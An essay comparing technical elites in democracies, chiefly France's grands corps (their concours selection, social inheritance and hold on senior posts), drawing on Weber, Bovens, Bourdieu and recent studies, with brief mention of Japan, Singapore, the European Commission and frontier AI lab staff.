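# Technical Elites in Democratic States: France's Grands Corps, Japan, Singapore, the European Commission and Frontier AI Staff

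## What a technical elite is, and the four cases

A technical elite is a small group whose public power comes from certified expertise and office, not from election or ownership. The expertise can be in law, public finance or general administration as well as engineering, provided that an examination or degree certifies it and gives access to posts with real authority. Technocracy is a system in which people chosen for their expertise rule or have a large share in ruling. A democracy can contain a technical elite without being a technocracy, and most arguments about such elites are about how large their share of power is.

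Since Napoleon's time, France has entrusted much of its industrial and financial administration to small bodies of state engineers and finance inspectors. Japan's economic ministries, Singapore's Administrative Service and the European Commission are comparable bodies in quite different settings. The researchers, engineers and technical managers who build the most capable AI models at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are a much newer group that may or may not belong in the same class.

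Elected politicians work alongside technical elites and sometimes know as much as they do, but voters can remove a politician from power at the next election. Owners of capital have power because of what they own, so a founder with a controlling stake needs no diploma or appointment. An expert who only advises doesn't control the decision, since whoever asked for the advice can ignore it. The term "technical elite" refers to a basis of power, and one person may hold power on several bases over a lifetime. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and Emmanuel Macron both belonged to the Inspection des finances, the inspectorate of the French finance ministry, before they became presidents of France, and their power as presidents came from voters.

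The line between deciding and advising is the hardest to draw, as the same inspectorate shows. According to the Inspection générale des finances' *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026), it works mostly at the government's request, on missions of three or four months, and whoever commissioned a report chooses whether to act on it and whether to publish it. As described, this is in-house consulting, but inspectors normally stay only four years before moving to posts where they do decide, and in 2025 the inspectors general held 84 seats on boards, committees and commissions. The inspectorate's members count as a technical elite much more because of those posts than because of the reports.

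### Weber on knowledge and secrecy

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) gave the classic account of how officials gain power over the people who are supposed to command them. In *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of his posthumous *Economy and Society*, he wrote that the political master faces the trained official as a dilettante faces an expert. He thought this held whether the master was a people armed with referendums, a parliament that can vote no confidence, an elected president or a hereditary king. The master can give orders and can often dismiss the official, but cannot judge whether an order was feasible or carried out well without knowing what the official knows. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued scornful decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as a dilettante's passing ideas. Weber even held that an absolute monarch is weaker against his officials than a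 constitutional one, because he depends for information on the people he is trying to control, while a constitutional king also hears public criticism of the administration.

Weber argued that officials have an advantage over the master they serve because they have knowledge that the master can neither check nor get elsewhere. He rejected the inference that officials are powerful because the state cannot do without them, since slave economies could not do without slaves, and the slaves did not rule.

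In *Parliament and Government in Germany under a New Political Order* (1918), Weber distinguished two kinds of knowledge that officials have. The first comes from specialist training, and an outsider can in principle match it by hiring other specialists. The second is official information, the concrete facts of a case, which officials get only through the administration's files, returns and reports from subordinates. Secrecy lets officials keep this information to themselves. Weber accepted that diplomacy and war need some secrecy, but he thought officials defended the "official secret" far beyond those fields because it shielded them from control.

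Weber's remedy was to give parliament a right of enquiry. Its committees would question experts and departmental officials under oath, call for files and inspect on the spot. The German parliament of the time, the Reichstag, had no such right, and Weber said this condemned it to ignorance as well as amateurism. He wanted the right held in reserve, since its existence would make the heads of departments give a proper account without its use. He thought it right that specialists should have the advantage over the minister in their own work, but he did not consider setting political goals a matter for expertise.

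This is a polemic, which Weber reworked from wartime newspaper articles, and its main evidence is an admiring contrast with British parliamentary committees. It also leaves a difficulty, since a governing majority has little wish to embarrass its own ministers. The German constitution of 1949 partly addresses this by requiring the Bundestag to open an inquiry when a quarter of its members demand one. Weber still seems right on his central point, that a legislature without access to the facts can dismiss people but can hardly supervise them.

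He allowed one exception to the superiority of officials. He thought businesses knew their own field better than the state did, because errors cause a firm losses and may put it out of business, while an official suffers nothing for a mistake in the statistics. He also thought secrets were safer in a company's books than in government files. If he was right, a technical elite inside private companies starts with an advantage over the state that no ministry had over its minister.

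### The four cases

A French corps is a body of officials under one set of rules for entry, pay and promotion. Beaumont (2010), in *Le Corps des mines et la géologie, deux siècles de relations*, counts 685 corps in 2004 and, after a round of mergers, 380 in 2009. Only a few are grands corps, the most prestigious, whose members enter young by competitive ranking and belong for a whole career. *Les mobilités entre les secteurs public et privé* (2025), a study by France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, examines how officials move between state and industry. It covers the Corps des Mines and the Corps des Ponts (the road and bridge engineers), which are technical by training, and the Inspection des finances, the Conseil d'État and the Cour des comptes itself, which are administrative. The grands corps are a small fraction of the roughly 15,000 people who, by the same study's estimate,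 hold the most responsible public posts, including ministers' personal staff.

The technical side took its modern form with the École polytechnique, which the revolutionary Convention founded in 1794. State engineers already worked in separate services with separate schools. *From Technical Corps to Technocratic Power*, a study of these engineers in the early nineteenth century, credits the new school with giving them a common identity. The Corps des Mines is older than its usual founding date, since the king's council created inspectors of mines in 1781. These men went unpaid when the Revolution gave mineral rights back to landowners. Beaumont reports that the name "Corps des mines" probably arose in 1790 at a meeting of engineers who feared that their service would disappear. A law of 21 April 1810 affirmed the state's right to administer mining through concessions, and a decree of 18 November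 organised the Corps to do this. The Corps had about 35 members in 1805 and 153 in 1914. It absorbed the state's telecommunications engineers some years before 2024, when 882 of its members worked in the civil service. It recruits ten to twenty people a year.

Among the administrative corps, the Inspection des finances took shape between 1801 and 1831. Napoleon Bonaparte created its forerunner, the Inspection générale du Trésor, on 6 September 1801. Pinaud (2017), in *L'Inspection générale du Trésor (1800-1814)*, says he wanted tighter control over tax collection. The government site Vie publique dates the present name to 1814, a merger with the inspectors of direct taxes to 1816, and the sole right to inspect the whole finance ministry to 1831, when the minister, Baron Louis, called the service his arm and his eye. At the end of 2025 it had 33 inspectors general and 73 investigating staff,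 including junior deputies and about ten data scientists. Charles de Gaulle's provisional government founded the École nationale d'administration (ENA) in 1945 to train senior officials for the whole state. Until then, the administrative corps had run their own entrance examinations. The Institut national du service public (INSP) replaced ENA in 2022.

In Japan the two most important bodies are the Ministry of Finance, which dates from 1869, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry. The government formed the latter in 1949 from an older commerce ministry and reorganised it in 2001 as the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Each ministry employs thousands of people, but the elite is the career track, which took in a few dozen entrants a year per ministry in the post-war decades. Both elites are administrative by training. Law and economics graduates, above all from the University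 of Tokyo, have filled most of the top posts. The trade ministry also recruits engineers, but they have seldom led it.

Singapore's Administrative Service grew out of the British colonial civil service and has worked under elected local governments since self-government in 1959. It is the top career track of the civil service, with a few hundred members at most in a public service of roughly 150,000. Most members are government scholarship holders. Many studied engineering or economics, but the service moves them between ministries as generalists, so its function is administrative whatever their degrees.

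The European Commission is the executive of the European Union. Its predecessor, the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, started work in 1952, and the Commission itself dates from 1958, under the Treaty of Rome. It has 27 commissioners, one from each member state, who lead a staff of about 32,000. Lawyers and economists have the most influence in this mainly administrative body, which also employs specialists in fields such as medicine, energy and food safety. The definition of a technical elite fits its permanent senior officials better than the commissioners, most of whom are former politicians nominated by national governments.

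### How democratic the settings are

France and Japan are democracies by any ordinary standard, though the French corps are older than universal suffrage and served kings, two emperors and the Vichy regime before serving the present republic. Japan has held free elections since 1946, but the Liberal Democratic Party governed almost without a break from 1955 to 2009, so ministries and ruling politicians had decades to get used to working together.

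Singapore is a harder case because the People's Action Party has won every general election since 1959, under electoral and media rules that favour it, although opposition parties stand and win seats and the count is not in serious dispute. No Singaporean official since then has had to serve a government of another party, so Singapore is weak evidence on how voters restrain experts. It is more useful on selection and careers, because few other states have picked their senior officials so early or planned their advancement so closely. It also shows what may happen to a technical elite when the governing party never changes.

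The European Commission's democratic basis is indirect. Elected national governments propose its president, and the European Parliament elects that person and approves the whole college of commissioners. The Commission is a useful comparison because it has many masters, whereas a French corps serves one state. It is an open question whether many masters control officials more tightly or give them more freedom.

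### Accountability

The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability in terms that can be checked against a real institution. An actor, either an official or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a minister, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can then ask questions, which opens a debate, and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

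The treasurer of a block of flats, for example, has to present the accounts to a meeting of the owners once a year. They ask why the roof cost twice the estimate, she explains, and they vote to approve the accounts or replace her. If she only pinned the accounts to the noticeboard, she would be transparent, but nobody would have held her to account. If the owners could ask questions but not act on the answers, the meeting would only be a briefing.

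For Bovens, consequences must be possible but need not be imposed, and they can be informal. Édith Cresson, a French member of the Commission who faced allegations of nepotism, had to answer in a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice, but Bovens also counts the ruin of her reputation and career. The forum does not have to impose the penalty itself. An audit office, for example, usually exposes waste and leaves a parliament or a minister to act. Under a definition this broad, almost any bad publicity can pass for accountability. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a stricter requirement from the political scientist Johan Olsen, who includes "building and applying capabilities for sanctioning". A forum that has the right to punish but lacks the staff, facts or will to use it does not meet that requirement.

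Weber's argument applies to the first step of this scheme. Official secrecy deprives the forum of information it needs for the later steps.

### Four questions

The same four questions can be put to a corps of mining engineers, a Tokyo ministry, a directorate in Brussels or an AI laboratory.

1. Who picks the members? It may be an examination board, a minister, a ruling party or the existing members, and whoever does it shapes what the group has in common before it starts work.
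2. What do they control that others cannot easily replace? Weber's slaves are the warning here. It is not enough that the work is necessary; the group must hold knowledge, posts or equipment that its masters cannot get from anyone else.
3. Where do they go next? An official who expects to end up in a company, a party or a public agency has a reason to keep its goodwill now.
4. Who can remove or punish them? The answer has to name a forum, the information it can demand and the consequences it can really bring about.

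## How examinations and elite schools select the French elite

Examiners pick most members of the French corps through a competition called a concours. The state announces a fixed number of places, a jury ranks the candidates, and the highest-ranked get the places. Most successful candidates come from the grandes écoles, selective schools that are separate from the universities and hold their own entrance concours. A future state engineer or finance inspector has therefore usually ranked high enough to win a place at least twice before starting work.

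### From preparatory class to corps

Camille, an imaginary student who is good at mathematics, enters a preparatory class at 18. This two-year course inside a lycée trains students almost solely for the concours. At 20 she sits the written papers for École polytechnique, which examiners mark without seeing her name, and then the orals. The school fixes the number of places, so her rank matters more than her mark. If she narrowly fails, she can repeat the second year or accept a place at a less prestigious engineering school.

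Students at Polytechnique compete again for places in the corps. According to Sagot (2023), in *Genre et haute fonction publique*, a working paper on women in the technical corps, the ranking at the end of the course is based on marks in science and social science, but also on sport and general attitude. Students who want a state career list the corps in order of preference. The school then goes down the ranking and gives each student their highest choice that still has a place. The Corps des Mines offers 10 to 15 places a year this way, plus two or three to students of the École normale supérieure (a grande école for future researchers and teachers) and two or three to students of the Mines and Télécom engineering schools.

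If Camille had preferred law and economics, she would have aimed for Sciences Po, the Paris school of political science, and then for ENA. *La voie étroite vers les sommets de la fonction publique* (Parodi, Périvier and Larat, 2025) describes ENA's external concours, the entrance competition for people finishing their studies, as it worked from 2016 to 2020. Candidates wrote five anonymous papers, on economics, public law, public finance, social questions and contemporary questions. About one in ten reached the five orals, which included an individual and a group interview, and about half of those won a place. At the end of the course, ENA ranked its students again, and they chose their posts in that order. The top students usually chose the Inspection des finances, the Conseil d'État or the Cour des comptes, until the reform of 2021 closed this direct route.

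ENA also ran an internal concours for serving officials, who came more often from modest families but seldom reached the top corps. *HEC-ENA, un couple qui marche* (Joly, 2011) found that the three corps offered little more than a tenth of the posts available to graduates who had entered ENA in the 1970s and 1980s. External entrants took about 90% of those corps posts. In the last classes with direct entry to the corps, from 2016 to 2022, they still took 81%, by Parodi and colleagues' count, though they made up only about half of each class. The state sometimes waived the entrance examination. Until 1986, it traditionally set aside two ENA places a year for Polytechnique graduates from the top third of their class.

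### A few hundredths of a mark

Suppose that 400 students in Camille's year enter the final ranking, and that their averages form a bell curve around 14 out of 20 with a standard deviation of one mark. Suppose too that the Corps des Mines has twelve places and everyone near the top wants one. The marks are invented, but the number of places is realistic. Around the twelfth rank there are about 28 students per mark, so students with adjacent ranks are about a twenty-eighth of a mark apart.

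| Rank | Average out of 20 | First choice | Corps obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 15.94 | Mines | Mines |
| 12 | 15.90 | Mines | Mines |
| 13 (Camille) | 15.86 | Mines | Ponts |
| 14 | 15.83 | Mines | Ponts |

Camille misses the Corps des Mines by 0.04 of a mark. Another half mark in a subject worth a tenth of the total would have put her ahead of the student in twelfth place, and no examiner can mark that precisely. Yet that student joins the corps at about 23 for a whole career. The corps has a small internal route for later entrants, but nobody ranks the two again at 35, when they have a record of work to compare.

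Disappointed candidates like Camille are common. In the Polytechnique class that entered in 2010, about half of the men and a quarter of the women who joined the Ponts had put the Mines first, according to Sagot. She uses these figures to challenge a standard defence of the ranking, that it sends the most motivated students to each corps. A student who most wanted the Mines is not obviously more motivated to work on roads and forests than a lower-ranked student who wanted that work from the start.

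The example shows how a tiny gap becomes a large one, but not how much of corps members' later success comes from the corps, because students at the top of a ranking may also be more able. Researchers could estimate the effect by following the last student admitted and the first refused over many years, since chance explains most of the gap in rank between them. Neither Joly nor Sagot makes that comparison, so the size of the effect is still uncertain.

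### Bourdieu and the meritocratic defence

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1930–2002) made the best-known case against this system in *The State Nobility* (1989). Bourdieu argued that schools reward cultural capital as if it were talent. By cultural capital he meant the way of speaking, general culture and knowledge of schools that children pick up in educated homes. Part of his evidence was a file that a philosophy teacher kept on the girls in a Paris preparatory class in the 1960s. Among pupils with similar marks, the teacher's comments became kinder as the parents' social position rose. In his account, years of such treatment have turned an inherited advantage into a certified one by the time of the concours, and both winners and losers believe that the winners earned it.

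He also claims that a concours measures candidates and consecrates those it admits. It draws a line between the last person admitted and the first refused, and the title then sets the two apart for life, much as a noble title would. Georges Pompidou, a graduate of the École normale supérieure who later became president, said that one is a normalien "as one is a prince by blood" (quoted in Benveniste 2021, *Like Father, Like Child*). Camille's case fits this part of the theory well.

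Bourdieu thought that the schools reject some children of the elite and admit some outsiders, which makes their selection credible. This is a shrewd argument, but it makes his theory hard to refute, because both the success and the failure of a privileged child fit it. Only figures on how often each happens can show how strongly elite status is inherited.

Defenders of the concours first contrast it with patronage. A minister can give a post to a nephew, but can't raise the nephew's mark on an anonymous paper or add a place for him once the jury has published the ranking. The system has also helped some people from modest backgrounds reach senior posts. Bodiguel's *La socialisation des hauts fonctionnaires* draws on about forty interviews, conducted in 1983 and 1984, with current and former directors in French ministries, including the sons of a woodcutter and a sewer worker.

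Both sides can accept that privileged children do better on average, but they disagree about where the inequality arises. If the marking favours these children, the concours is not the fair test its defenders claim. It may still be a fair test if the inequality comes from families, schools and decisions about whether to apply, although candidates had very unequal chances to prepare for it.

### Whose children get in

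Benveniste's study measures inheritance in these schools over the longest period. The 2021 version covers 224,264 graduates of ten leading grandes écoles, born between 1866 and 1995, who were in roughly the top 0.36% of the population by education. The lists give names but no parents, so he inferred family links from surnames. If 2,000 men in one generation share a surname and one of them is a graduate, a student with that name in the next generation has about one chance in 2,000 of being his son. If only five men have the name, the chance is one in five. Benveniste applied this reasoning to every surname, so he could use the whole dataset, whereas earlier researchers had kept only the rare names.

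Among people born in the late nineteenth century, graduates' children were 154 times as likely as others to get into one of these schools. For every cohort born since 1916, the figure has stayed between 72 and 83. Having a grandfather or great-grandfather who graduated from one of the schools multiplied the chances by 30 to 54. Over more than a century, descendants of the nobility went from 15 times the average chance of getting in to 9 times. People born in Paris, about 5% of the population, made up 38 to 48% of graduates throughout the period. The 2023 version of Benveniste's study expands the dataset to 285,286 graduates and finds that graduates' children were about 80 times as likely as others to get in. Benveniste was still revising the paper for the *Journal of Human Resources* in March 2026, according to his *Curriculum vitae* (2026).

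Although children whose fathers graduated from these schools are 80 times as likely to get in, more than four students in five come from other families, because very few people have a graduate father. If one child in 500 does, these children fill about one place in seven, which agrees with Benveniste's own figure of 13 to 17% of students. Tracing families by surname misses what passes through mothers and may confuse a nephew with a son.

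Studies that classify families by occupation find more movement. Benveniste summarises a 2021 study for the Institut des politiques publiques, a Paris research institute, in which Bonneau and colleagues used administrative records for 23 highly selective grandes écoles. Among children born in 1988, those from very privileged families had 30 times the odds of admission of those from underprivileged families. For children born in 1995, the ratio was 20. Pupils from Paris lycées were again over-represented. But the study also found that the make-up of the grandes écoles as a whole had hardly changed since the mid-2000s. In 2016–17, 64% of students came from very privileged families and 9% from underprivileged families, and 42% of students were women.

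Both kinds of study can be right, because the number of executives grew greatly over the century. "Child of an executive" came to describe a larger and less select group, while "child of a Polytechnique graduate" stayed rare. Inheritance also looks much weaker in a broader elite. *To what degree is membership in France's socio-occupational elite inherited from parents?*, from the national demographic institute (INED), examines the top 3% of the working population and finds that 23% of this group had a parent in the same group, compared with 5% of people on average.

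The latest official figures cover all engineering schools, most of them far less selective than Polytechnique. The higher education ministry's statistics service, MESRE-SIES (2026), counted 157,600 students in the engineering cycle in 2025–26. Of those with a known background, 53.6% had a parent who was a senior manager, a professional or a teacher, and 4.4% had a working-class parent. Five years earlier the shares were 51.4% and 5.7%. On these figures, social inheritance in French engineering as a whole is strong and growing slightly. Preparatory classes supplied 34% of new entrants overall, but 64% in the public schools under ministries other than higher education, a group that includes Polytechnique.

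### What anonymous papers can equalise

Parodi and colleagues provide the most direct test of the meritocratic defence. They matched ENA's records for 2016 to 2020 with those of the Sciences Po preparatory year, which 72% of successful external candidates had attended. They had each student's mock examination marks and used grants and tuition fees to identify the family's income bracket. This let them compare students from different income brackets who had done equally well in the mock examinations.

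Much of the selection took place before the concours. In the preparatory year, 43% of students whose parents' occupations were known came from households with two senior managers or professionals, compared with 5% of the general population. That year, 61% of the students from privileged families registered for ENA, compared with 40% of those from modest families. Women made up about 60% of Sciences Po students but 44% of the preparatory year, and only 30% of the women from modest families in that year registered. Money probably explains part of this, since another year of preparation is expensive. Each extra attempt at the concours multiplied the odds of passing the written papers by 1.34. Among applicants, men from privileged families made 1.93 attempts on average, and women from modest families made 1.62.

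On the written papers, the odds of passing were 1.85 times as high for privileged students as for those from modest backgrounds. Among men, the gap nearly disappeared once Parodi and colleagues accounted for mock-examination marks, practice and previous attempts. This supports the defence, because similarly prepared men could expect about the same result whether their families were rich or poor.

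Among women, however, those from modest families had only about 0.4 times the odds of those from privileged families at the same measured level. The markers saw no names, so they can't have acted on a candidate's sex or address. Parodi and colleagues suggest that stress or a feeling of not belonging lowered these women's performance on the day. They concede that the mock examinations measured level imperfectly because they were voluntary. The result rests on 1,256 applications, and the contrast between men and women is significant only at the 10% level, so another five years of data could weaken it. If it holds, anonymous marking doesn't ensure that every candidate can show what she knows.

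Anonymity also covered less of the contest than its defenders imply, because the jury saw the candidates at the orals. Among candidates who got that far, average written marks had a standard deviation of 0.9, compared with 2.4 for average oral marks. If the two halves had equal weight and their marks were uncorrelated, the orals produced nearly nine tenths of the variation in these candidates' final totals. Parodi and colleagues found no sign that the orals disadvantaged women or students from modest families, but the sample was too small to rule it out.

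### Women and the Corps des Mines

Women made up 4% of the people admitted to ENA between 1945 and 1970 and 35% between 2001 and 2019, according to Favier's *Énarques et femmes* (2020). Polytechnique first admitted women in 1972, when they were 6 of its 302 new students, and by 2017 they were 18.6% of the class. Women were 29.3% of engineering students in 2025–26, according to MESRE-SIES.

A shortage of women in the schools that supply the technical corps does not seem to fully explain why so few women join them, although an official report to the prime minister blamed the schools in 2022. Sagot tested this explanation by reconstructing the yearly intake of the corps from the official gazette, alumni directories and LinkedIn pages. Women's share of the Corps des Mines stayed mostly below 20% from 1985 to 2022, with a slight rise at the end, while their share of Polytechnique classes tripled.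 More than half of the women who have entered the Mines since 1990 came through the École normale supérieure or the Mines and Télécom schools, which have only two or three places each. The École normale supérieure also teaches literature and social science, so its students are a different population from Polytechnique's. But the Mines and Télécom schools have about as few women as Polytechnique, and they sent proportionally more of them to the corps.

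So the supply of women can't be the whole explanation. Sagot also studied the preference lists of the Polytechnique classes of 2010 to 2018. Men listed the Mines even when they had no chance of getting it, while women mostly listed what they were likely to get. This shows a difference in confidence, but it can't account for many missing women. The school allocates places by rank, so leaving the Mines off the list matters only for a woman near the cut-off. The ranking itself probably matters more, since about 8% of the men on the list finished in the top ten, against 5% of the women. With an intake of 10 to 20 people a year, one more woman raises the yearly share of women by five points or more, so only the long trend deserves much weight.

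### What shared schooling adds

Selection determines who joins the group, and the years at school may change how its members behave. Writers on the French elite commonly say that members get to know each other at school, learn to approach problems in the same way, and come to feel entitled to lead. There is much less evidence about these effects than about selection.

Recruits to a corps as small as the Mines almost certainly know each other, because they train together for three years. It is harder to establish whether this changes their careers, because people who share a school also tend to share a background. NHH's *First Generation Elite* (2025), by the economists Sarah Cattan, Kjell Salvanes and Emma Tominey, addresses this problem by using a lottery in how Norwegian schools assess pupils. It finds that having schoolmates with elite-educated parents raises a pupil's chances of entering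 an elite programme and their later earnings. The study shows that such an effect can exist, but it covers secondary-school pupils in Norway, so the size of the effect in a French corps remains unknown.

*Political and Business Dynasties* (2024), also by Benveniste, follows 103,309 graduates of twelve grandes écoles, born between 1931 and 1975, into national politics and company boards. Sons of political and business leaders reached these positions substantially more often than graduates of the same schools with other fathers. Families apparently provide an advantage beyond the diploma and the classmates.

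The measured evidence on common methods concerns only the examination. Parodi and colleagues found that each extra mock paper at Sciences Po was associated with a gain of 0.13 to 0.39 of a mark in that subject, other things equal. Students can therefore learn the form of answer that the jury wants, and those who succeed have practised it for a year or more. It is plausible that they go on to treat every problem of government as a paper to be written in that form, but these studies have not measured this.

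The evidence for a sense of entitlement comes mainly from interviews. Some of Bodiguel's directors described getting into ENA as natural or automatic. One, who was serving his sixth minister, said that he loved taking examinations and that each new minister felt like another examination passed. Such remarks are evidence of an attitude, but forty interviews with people who reached the top can't show how common it is or what produced it. Sixty-five per cent of these directors had a father in public service, so many of them probably acquired their confidence at home.

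## How a French corps keeps hold of senior posts

People enter a corps through the concours at about 23, and the corps then influences where they work for the next forty years. Ministers and the president make the senior appointments, and a corps has no legal right to most of the posts its members hold. But it has a steady supply of suitable candidates and an office that keeps track of where each of them works, and civil service rules make it safe for them to change jobs.

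### A career from first post to general council

Hugo, an imaginary student, took the last place in the Corps des Mines, just ahead of Camille. He joins a very small class. In 2008, nine Polytechnique students chose the Mines, 33 the Ponts and 14 the telecommunications corps, according to *Mission d'étude sur l'avenir des corps d'ingénieurs de l'Etat* (Canepa and Folz, 2009), a report to the prime minister.

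A small intake keeps the title rare and protects each member's prospects. Suppose, with invented figures, that a corps can usually fill 60 senior posts and each holder stays five years, so twelve posts fall vacant every year. An intake of 15 a year leaves 0.8 vacancies per recruit, and most members can expect a senior post at some point, while an intake of 60 leaves only 0.2. Canepa and Folz reasoned similarly when they suggested at least halving the engineering corps' intake from its level at the start of the decade. The state was cutting directors' posts, and they thought only a matching cut in recruitment would keep these careers attractive. They also doubted that anyone could manage careers individually in a group of more than 600 to 1,000 senior officials.

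Hugo stays a member of the corps whatever post he holds. French law separates an official's grade, which belongs to the person, from the post. A minister can remove Hugo from a directorate, but he remains a mining engineer with a grade and a salary. The Premier ministre's *Décret n° 2009-63 du 16 janvier 2009* (2009), which governs the corps, sets out three grades. Under it, Hugo can become a chief engineer about five years after his training and a general engineer after fifteen years of service. In exchange, he owes the state eight years of service and must pay compensation if he leaves early.

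The decree makes the economy minister responsible for managing the mining engineers, but in practice the vice-president of the Conseil général de l'économie, the ministry's advisory and inspection council, acts as head of the corps. This office advises members on their next move and suggests names to employers with a vacancy. Mines Paris – PSL promises applicants "personalized career management" in its guide, *Corps des Mines*. In some other corps, the main employer manages careers while the general council has only moral authority. Kessler writes in *L'évasion des membres du Conseil d'État vers le secteur privé* that the Conseil d'État's own office looked for a suitable member when a public company asked for one. Unlike the Inspection des finances and the Corps des Mines, it had no regular contacts in private firms.

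A head of corps also knows things about its members that the government does not. Canepa and Folz complained that the state knew its senior managers poorly, and they took their figures on the size of each corps from the corps themselves rather than from the civil service directorate. This knowledge of people is an example of Weber's official information. A minister who needs a capable engineer quickly can ask the head of the corps, who knows the candidates, or search without much help.

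Hugo's first post, at about 26, is typically in a regional service that inspects industrial sites, where he supervises older and more experienced staff. A Ponts engineer traditionally began in a département, one of France's roughly hundred districts, and was responsible for roads and bridges. These posts let young officials make real decisions and build a record they can show later. Canepa and Folz found that too many young engineers skipped this stage and went straight to administrative work in Paris. They thought the corps owed part of their legitimacy to members who had done technical work.

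Later, Hugo can hope for posts that mining engineers have usually held. In *Les grands corps et l'alternance de 1981*, a mid-1980s study, Poirmeur calls such posts *chasses gardées*, or private hunting grounds. Members of the Conseil d'État traditionally served as secretary-general of the government and as head of the civil service directorate. Mining engineers were strongest in the industry ministry, including its energy directorates, which mattered a great deal for nuclear power. In *L'Ère des technocrates* (1987, first published in 1973), Thoenig described a corps's advantages as a monopoly rent that members want to preserve and pass on to new members. The custom probably sustains itself, because if a directorate's deputies also come from the corps, a minister who wants an experienced successor will find most of the candidates in the corps.

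Secondment lets Hugo take risks, because if his minister loses office or his agency closes, he can return to his corps without having fallen behind for promotion. Kessler explains that a member of the Conseil d'État on secondment to a public body keeps the right to promotion and a pension, and that some secondments lasted twenty years. A member who takes leave to join a private firm loses both rights and must resign when the leave runs out. The mining engineers' decree normally allows secondment after four years, and the time away counts towards both the eight years owed and the fifteen needed for the top grade. Poirmeur found that in the mid-1980s, 53% of mining engineers and 64% of finance inspectors were working outside their corps, many of them in companies.

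The corps also have duties that reach across ministries. The Conseil d'État advises on government bills, the Cour des comptes audits public spending, and any minister may give mining engineers a scientific, administrative, economic or social task. Poirmeur argues that such work lets the corps claim competence in every field of government. The work also occupies members between senior posts. Canepa and Folz found some general councils overcrowded, apparently with several hundred senior officials in all, and weren't sure the state was using them well. Because members are guaranteed a return to their corps, the state keeps paying people for whom it has no suitable post.

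Hugo might also spend two or three years on a minister's personal staff, known as the cabinet. There he would prepare decisions, including the choice of directors, and he would be well placed to become a director himself. In 1980, members of the five leading corps held 59 cabinet posts. At their peak under Giscard d'Estaing, they held a quarter of all such posts.

Membership also gives some protection when things go wrong. Poirmeur reports that the Corps des Mines mobilised to defend Pierre Guillaumat, a mining engineer who had chaired the state oil company Elf when it spent heavily on a fraudulent method of detecting oil from aircraft. A corps that manages its members' careers and protects its own prestige is unlikely to judge them severely.

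### How the Ponts engineers won the Ministry of Equipment

In the early 1960s the engineers of the Ponts et Chaussées corps were powerful in the départements but weak in Paris, where the government was creating influential planning and coordination posts. The chief engineer of a département controlled its public works and had almost the standing of the prefect, the government's representative there. Cities were also growing fast, but the Ministry of Construction was responsible for town planning.

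Thoenig developed his account of what followed with the sociologist Erhard Friedberg in a 1970 research report. Alain Billon summarises the report in *Pour mémoire* (2006), a history journal published by the ministry's own Comité d'histoire. In 1963 a group of young engineers led by Georges Pébereau took control of the corps's professional association, the PCM. They wanted to free the corps from most of the routine management of departmental services, so that members could move to more visible posts in Paris, public bodies and companies. They also wanted to take over town planning, which meant absorbing the Ministry of Construction. The association's bulletin, PCM (1968), later dated the corps's turning point to two study days in December 1963, when the corps resolved to break with routine and rethink its role in the nation.

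The engineers then prepared for two years. Late in 1964 one of them, Émile Bideau, wrote that the work of the ministries for construction, public works and the interior should be divided differently, and that his corps could help because it already worked across ministries. In January 1965 the association's committee proposed joint action by the technical staff of Construction and Public Works. Bideau found an ally inside the target ministry, the inspector general Jacques Foch. On 25 September, at Pébereau's request, the two men sent both ministers' cabinets a paper recommending that the ministries merge their local services. Before the end of the year the association drafted a plan for a possible "ministère de l'Équipement". The government created a ministry with that name on 7 January 1966, under Edgard Pisani.

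The political scientist Catherine Grémion, whose explanation Billon also summarises, attributed the reform to de Gaulle and Pisani rather than to the corps. De Gaulle wanted a stronger state with the prefect in charge of each département. Pisani, a former prefect, had already merged the agriculture ministry's local services, and he had discussed a merger of Construction and Public Works with de Gaulle in 1964 and 1965. Thoenig and Friedberg accepted that Pisani had an important influence. The government also created a large Ministry of Social Affairs from Labour and Health at the same time, without any help from the Ponts engineers, which supports Grémion's explanation. Some merger of Construction and Public Works would therefore probably have happened without them, but the corps had more influence on its form and on who would run it. In the original 2004 report, held in the archive of the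 ministry's general council, the CGEDD, Billon wrote that Pisani relied on the ambitions of the Ponts engineers.

Construction was the main loser, because it stopped being a separate ministry and its local offices became part of new departmental directorates, most of them headed by Ponts engineers. Officials and planners who had run urban policy now often worked under people trained to build roads. The state's public works engineers, a lower-ranking corps, supported the change because they stood to take over the local management that the Ponts engineers were leaving.

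The Ponts engineers gained a ministry with authority over housing, transport and town planning, and a new speciality to justify their place in it, but they did not get everything they wanted. PCM (1966) objected to dividing the country into urban and rural areas, which would have limited the new ministry's reach in the countryside. Pisani had recently given the agriculture ministry its own corps for rural engineering, and the two corps competed for local authorities' business for decades. By 1980 the Ponts engineers held 15 central directorates, more than any other grand corps. Without a count from before 1966, we cannot tell how much of this they owed to the merger.

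Thoenig and Friedberg thought the young leaders' methods were solid enough to give the impression, "if not the means", of solving urban problems better than before. The corps won control of this field because its plan was credible, and became expert in urban problems afterwards.

### Why the corps last

The 1981 election tested the corps's hold on these posts. The left came to power for the first time since 1958, and many Socialists regarded the grands corps as a privileged clan close to Giscard d'Estaing. Poirmeur counted grands corps members at three levels before and after the election. The right-hand column covers deputy directors, heads of service and sub-directors.

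| Corps | Cabinets, 1980 → 1985 | Directors, 1980 → 1985 | Deputy level, 1980 → 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseil d'État | 10 → 13 | 10 → 12 | 4 → 3 |
| Cour des comptes | 12 → 2 | 3 → 10 | 6 → 8 |
| Inspection des finances | 15 → 7 | 12 → 4 | 16 → 16 |
| Mines | 11 → 7 | 5 → 4 | 23 → 23 |
| Ponts | 11 → 11 | 15 → 9 | 50 → 53 |
| Total | 59 → 40 | 45 → 39 | 99 → 103 |

The new ministers could exclude corps members where they chose their staff freely. Cabinets had also nearly doubled in size, so the 40 remaining corps members made up only about 7% of cabinet staff. Almost nothing changed one level below the directors. Poirmeur could not identify the corps of several dozen officials at this level and assumed they were outsiders, but only large errors could hide a collapse in the corps' presence there.

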